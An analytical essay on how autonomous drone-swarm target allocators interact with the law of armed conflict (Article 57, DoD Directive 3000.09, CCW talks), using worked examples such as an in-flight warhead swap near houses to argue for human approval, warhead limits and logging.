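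The risk that contractors will set costs on different scales is especially high for the Orchestrator, because it has to work with vehicles from many manufacturers. It needs a common scale, and the body most likely to impose one is the Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems, which the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes the "single joint integrator" for all such programmes. The office could require every supplier to state what its software assumes a vehicle is worth and to let the commander change that figure before launch.

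## What law and military policy require a person to decide

The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems could require suppliers to disclose the value their software assigns to a vehicle, but that would be a purchasing rule. The older, more general law on attacks deals with targets, weapons and the people who choose them, so it covers only some of the numbers in an allocator.

### Article 57 of Additional Protocol I

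Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. The duties fall on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They have to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum
- refrain from an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage
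- choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least

An attacker must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the duty to verify targets is also part of customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty.

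Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four tasks for the attacker: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a kind of object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is one. A person who picks a specific target can complete all four before launch. If the operator names only a category, such as enemy launchers, the software has to do the last task in flight.

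Article 57 therefore covers the identification threshold, such as the 90% confidence that the Air Force laboratory's search munitions needed before an attack. Whoever sets the threshold does part of the verification for every attack that follows, and Sari lists setting it among the tasks that people perform before launch.

The duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least can conflict with the score. Suppose that destroying either of two bridges would stop an enemy column, so both have a value of 8, and the group has one drone left. The drone has an 82% chance of destroying the bridge beside a market and an 80% chance of destroying the other. The weapon-target formula gives 6.56 for the first and 6.4 for the second, so the algorithm sends the drone to the bridge beside the market. Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the other bridge. To prevent this error, someone has to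 know about the market and either take the first bridge off the list or subtract more than 0.16 from its score.

A target value only compares a target with the others on the list, so it does not measure military advantage in the legal sense. A staff could multiply every value by ten without making any attack more useful. An engineer could subtract expected civilian harm from the value, but would first have to decide how much value offsets a given amount of harm, which is a judgment about proportionality. Article 57 has little bearing on most of the other numbers, such as the bundle limit or the fuel penalty, unless they change which targets the group attacks or what it uses to attack them.

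### A larger warhead near houses

Suppose an officer approves attacks on a radar in open country, worth 10, and a launcher near some houses, worth 8. Two drones are available, one with a large warhead and one with a small warhead. The large warhead has a 90% chance of destroying either target, and the small one has a 60% chance. The plan sends the large warhead to the radar and the small one to the launcher, which scores 9 + 4.8 = 13.8. The opposite pairing would score 13.2. The officer's staff expect the small warhead to break windows in the houses and the large one to bring a house down.

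In flight, the small drone gets a better view of the radar, and its chance of destroying the radar rises to 70%. The opposite pairing now scores 7 + 7.2 = 14.2, so the allocator swaps the drones' targets. The large warhead now flies towards the houses, although nobody has changed a target value or added a target.

The officer's verification of both targets still holds if nothing about them has changed. The judgment about harm at the radar probably holds too, since a smaller warhead is now going there. But nobody has judged the harm the large warhead could do at the launcher. The officer considered only the small one there, and the engineer who wrote the formula had never seen the houses and included no term for them.

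The swap also changes both sides of the proportionality test, raising the expected harm and increasing the chance of destroying the launcher from 60% to 90%. If the launcher had been about to fire on a town, the officer might well have approved the large warhead, but that would have been a new decision.

NATO's ordinary targeting process might not catch the problem. In Sari's account of the doctrine, staff consider possible weapons and assess proportionality before a target goes on the final prioritised list. Just before the attack, operators confirm that they are attacking the validated target. The allocator makes its swap between these two stages, and the launcher would still pass the second check because it is the validated target.

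*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter version of the same argument, describes three ways to meet duties that arise after launch. The system can return the decision to a person, make the legal assessment itself, or break off when an attack would raise questions it can't handle. Sari notes wide agreement that current systems can't judge proportionality. Breaking off is a serious drawback for a weapon that finds its own targets, because it would have to do so whenever any civilian harm was expected. The drawback is much smaller here, because the allocator can keep the pairing that the officer's staff assessed and lose 0.4 points, or about 3% of the score.

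The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view of when people must decide. It holds that people can't delegate decisions about lawfulness to machines, so before activating an autonomous weapon, the user must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari objects that a person can't verify a target that the weapon hasn't yet found. That objection applies to search munitions but not to this case, because the officer chose both targets. Two drones and two targets allow only four pairings, so staff could assess all four before take-off. On either view, a person should have considered the choice to send the large warhead to the launcher before it went there.

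### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. Sari's paper, from August 2026, cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

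By these definitions, the two drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selected the radar and the launcher. The swap doesn't change this, since the definition depends on who selected the targets, not who matched them with weapons. Golden Horde's bombs are harder to classify, because in the second test they divided the targets among themselves after an unexpected one appeared. Whether an operator had "selected" the unexpected target depends on how specific the planner's rules were.

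The general requirement of human judgment seems to cover the swap, because sending a larger warhead towards houses is a decision about the use of force. But the word "appropriate" leaves unclear whether an officer has to approve the target, the pairing or the values that led to it. A programme office could reasonably argue that approving the two targets was enough, and a military lawyer could reply that nobody had exercised judgment about the explosion near the houses.

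### The UN talks and the 2026 review conference

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and technical components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it.

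Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, argues that the new wording may cover much looser networks, in which the sensor that finds a target, the software that processes the data and the weapon that attacks can change from one moment to the next. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, an allocator could count as part of the weapon system even when it runs on a separate computer. States might then have to include it in the legal review that the protocol requires for new weapons, and the reviewers could ask to see the objective function.

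The text distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a category of targets. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a specific group is one determined by the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it decides which objects to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The text therefore covers an allocator that picks launchers from everything it finds in a valley. The officer's radar and launcher look like a specific group, so the text probably doesn't cover the warhead swap. This is uncertain because the chair also said that what matters is what a system is capable of doing, and the same drones might be able to find their own targets.

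For the systems it covers, the report requires control and human judgement. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, adds that people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That requirement comes closest to requiring a commander to know what the weights do. In the example, an officer could hardly claim to understand the system's effects without knowing that the drones swap once the small one's chance against the radar passes 66%.

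Governments disagree about how much the elements require. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control should not mean constant direct control in every phase, and that one paragraph still allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. On that reading, the officer had already authorised the swap if "two drones, two targets" counts as a set of mission parameters, but not if the parameters also include which warhead goes where.

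The elements are not binding. Austria wanted the review conference in November 2026 to start negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another round of discussion would not solve the remaining issues. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report understated the progress but was enough of a basis for negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

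The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations and reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

Some of the proposed limits would be easy to build into an allocator. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* describes an earlier call for states to limit the types of targets, the duration and the scope of operations. Each could be a hard constraint that removes options before the software scores them. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. That rule would keep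 the radar and the launcher on the target list but remove a civilian bridge carrying troops. Such constraints limit what the group may attack, but they don't determine how much weight each remaining target gets or which warhead is assigned to it.

### Using up one's own drones

Article 57 protects civilians and civilian objects, so it doesn't limit how many of its own uncrewed drones a force may expend. The laboratory's sacrifice rule, which expends the munition with the least fuel, raises no legal question as long as the attack itself is lawful. Command policy mainly determines how many drones a force risks for a result and which it keeps for the next day.

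Expending a drone also affects the people who depend on it. Suppose a quadcopter relays an infantry patrol's radio traffic, and the allocator assigns the same low penalty to losing it as to losing any other quadcopter. If the software sends it against a truck, the patrol loses contact with its headquarters. The score would not reflect this unless someone had raised the penalty for losing that drone or listed the relay as a task.

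Losing a drone can also affect the precautions the law requires. In the warhead example, a third drone might be watching the road to the houses in case the residents come back. If the allocator expends it on another target, the officer loses the best source of information about who is near the launcher. The penalty the allocator assigns to losing a camera drone then helps determine how much verification remains feasible.

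### Does a weight express the commander's judgment?

One argument for weights is that they put a commander's intent into a form that other people can check. The US Air Force's 1998 targeting guide made this argument for models in general. It also gets some support from Sari's standard for delegating a verification task, which requires that the operator be able to anticipate how the system will perform and account afterwards for what it did. A staff can run a hundred simulated missions with the launcher's value set to 8 and show the commander the results, which it can't do with an instruction to treat the launcher as important. But the argument works only if somebody runs the simulations and the commander sees the results.

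In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that those who use military force have a duty to exercise discretion in each case, and that fixing such judgments in software beforehand doesn't meet it. On this view, the duty would still be unmet even if a general had personally chosen the 8. The warhead example gives their argument some support, since the officer's approval was out of date within minutes. Their argument is less persuasive for a constraint such as a rule against large warheads near the houses, which protects the residents because it applies regardless of circumstances.

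Others worry that using weights leaves the judgment to engineers. The robotics researchers Dias, Zlot and colleagues almost conceded this when they defined a market's objective function as a statement of the system designer's preferences. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, records broad agreement in the UN talks that people, not machines, must apply legal rules. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the talks, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots similarly welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

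Those principles don't settle which person is responsible. That person could be an engineer who chose a default value years before the war. Article 57 puts its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, which would not obviously include the engineer. If the engineer is excluded, the officer who launches the drones would carry those duties without having seen the default value.

A third group of papers describes control as shared by many people at different stages. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) bases this case on the practice of air targeting. A pilot may release a bomb on a target that other people found, verified and approved, so looking only at the pilot's last action misses most of the human control. Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) takes up the problem for groups of robots. One person can't direct every member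 of a large swarm, so much of the control has to come from the swarm's design and from the commands people give to the whole group. Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli also wrote a 2020 overview of swarm robotics for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Recent work mostly builds on this view. Sari argues that compliance with the law comes from the system, its operator and the surrounding decision-making process together. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a new report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute places part of the control at the purchasing stage, when states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If the contract doesn't require a way to limit warheads by target, the officer may be unable to impose a limit later.

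Shared control is probably the most accurate description of how armed forces work, but it allows each person to assume someone else has dealt with the problem. In the warhead example, the staff assessed the pairing they had planned. The engineer may have expected planners to forbid any dangerous pairing, and the operator saw two approved targets. All three did their jobs reasonably well, but nobody considered the use of the large warhead near the houses.

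Shared control also makes mistakes harder to trace. Conn (2025) warns that an error in one part of a weapon system can cause errors in the parts linked to it. If glare on the small drone's camera had caused the rise from 60% to 70%, the wrong probability would have changed the pairing and led to a larger explosion near the houses. An investigator who looked only at the drone that struck the launcher would find nothing wrong with it.

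### Approving and recording the numbers

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), by the German parliament's research service, lists criteria for effective human control, including understanding the system, being able to predict and monitor it, having an effective way to intervene, and being able to attribute responsibility. For an allocator, the obvious way to meet these criteria is for a commander to approve the numbers before launch and for the drones to record how they used those numbers. The warhead example shows that exactly what the commander approves makes a large difference.

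| What the officer approves | Effect on the warhead swap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target values | None, because the values stayed at 10 and 8 | One number per target |
| Every pairing of warhead type and target | Prevents it | 60 assessments for three warhead types and 20 targets |
| The largest warhead allowed on each target | Prevents it | 20 limits, some of which may leave a target without an attacker |
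| Every change of pairing in flight | The officer decides | A working link and time to answer |

Approving the target values is the easiest to organise, but it would not have protected the people in the houses. A warhead limit for each target probably achieves the most for the effort. It is a hard constraint, an officer can understand it without knowing the formula, and it still applies when the link fails. Approving each pairing leaves the software more options, because an officer can look at two targets near civilians and allow the large warhead at one but not the other.

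Sari considers it self-defeating to bring a person back into the decision after launch, because it slows the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 1.7 kilometres while it waits a minute for an answer. But the software could swap two drones with identical warheads without asking, and request approval only when a target would get a larger warhead than the one the staff assessed. If no answer came, it would keep the old pairing.

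A general limit on reassignment would be simpler but less precise. The 1.05 factor that the search munitions use to favor keeping a job would raise the score of the officer's original pairing from 13.8 to 14.49, above the swap's 14.2, and so prevent the swap. But the factor takes no account of the houses, so if the small drone's chance against the radar had risen to 75%, the swap would have scored 14.7 and gone ahead.

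Recording the bids would help a later investigation. The June 2026 draft of the UN text required the critical functions of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some participants had complained in January that such wording was missing, according to *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks. A useful record would also need the value, kill probability and discount behind each bid, the version of the formula, and the name of whoever approved the settings.

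The record would take little storage. If 20 drones each recorded a bid on 20 targets every second for half an hour, they would produce 720,000 numbers, or about 6 megabytes. Preserving the record is harder, because a one-way drone destroys its own when it attacks. It would have to send a copy to another drone or to headquarters first, and the extra transmissions could help an enemy locate it. An enemy who captured a drone with the record on board would also learn what the force considers valuable. Encryption reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

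A strict limit can lead to deaths as well as a lower score. Suppose the enemy shoots down the small drone, and the launcher then prepares to fire on a town. An analyst raises the launcher's value to 20, so sending the large warhead there would score 18, against 9 for the radar. The officer's warhead limit still rules this out. The officer can weigh the risk to the houses against the risk to the town and lift the limit, but only if the link works. Otherwise, the drone flies on to the radar and the launcher fires.
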